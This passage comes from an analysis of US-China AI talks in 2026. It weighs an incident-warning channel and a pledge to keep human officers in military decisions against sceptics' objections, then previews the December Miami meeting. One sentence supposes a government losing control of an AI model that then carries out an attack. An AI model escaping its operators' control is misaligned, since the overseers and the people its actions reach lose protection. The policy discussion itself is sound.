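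Sceptics reply that neither side has given anything up. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded after the May summit that strategic competition was unchanged. Harjani expects little change in the competition even if the channel works, because companies will keep pressing for an advantage. The talks may also have survived for reasons unrelated to AI. Both governments wanted to preserve a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027, and they still had to finalise tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods. Trump attributed the good relations to the two leaders themselves, telling Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

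In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that a nonbinding promise to cooperate can be uninformative even in a trust dilemma, where each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. A state that secretly intends to race still does better if its rival holds back, so it would make the same promise of restraint as an honest state, and the promise should not change the rival's mind.

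Incident warnings are different, because a government that has lost control of a model has good reason to admit it. Its rival can often verify the warning by checking whether the attack comes from the addresses listed. The sceptics are right that these agreements require little sacrifice, but this is a weak objection to the incident channel, since sharing the nuclear locks of the 1960s also required little sacrifice.

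Their objection is much stronger against the promise on military decisions. A state that planned to automate its targeting would gain if its rival kept slower human officers in charge, so it would also sign the promise. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect this agreement. He may be right about launching a major operation, which neither president would want to leave to a machine. But in a fast-moving battle, an army that waits for an officer to approve each shot could lose to one that doesn't, so each side would have a reason to choose the loosest version of what Bessent described.

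### Before the Miami meeting

Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade is likely to take up much of the meeting, since the tariff cuts and the future of the truce are unsettled. In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). If the bill passes with those controls, they will again test whether the incident channel can survive a dispute over technology.

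The leaders could improve the channel considerably without any new concession by publishing a definition of a reportable incident, naming the offices that will answer at any hour and ordering a test call. Their officials could also sign the memorandum on military crises, if they have not already done so. The easiest way to improve the promise about human involvement would be for both governments to publish the same sentence, as they did after Lima.
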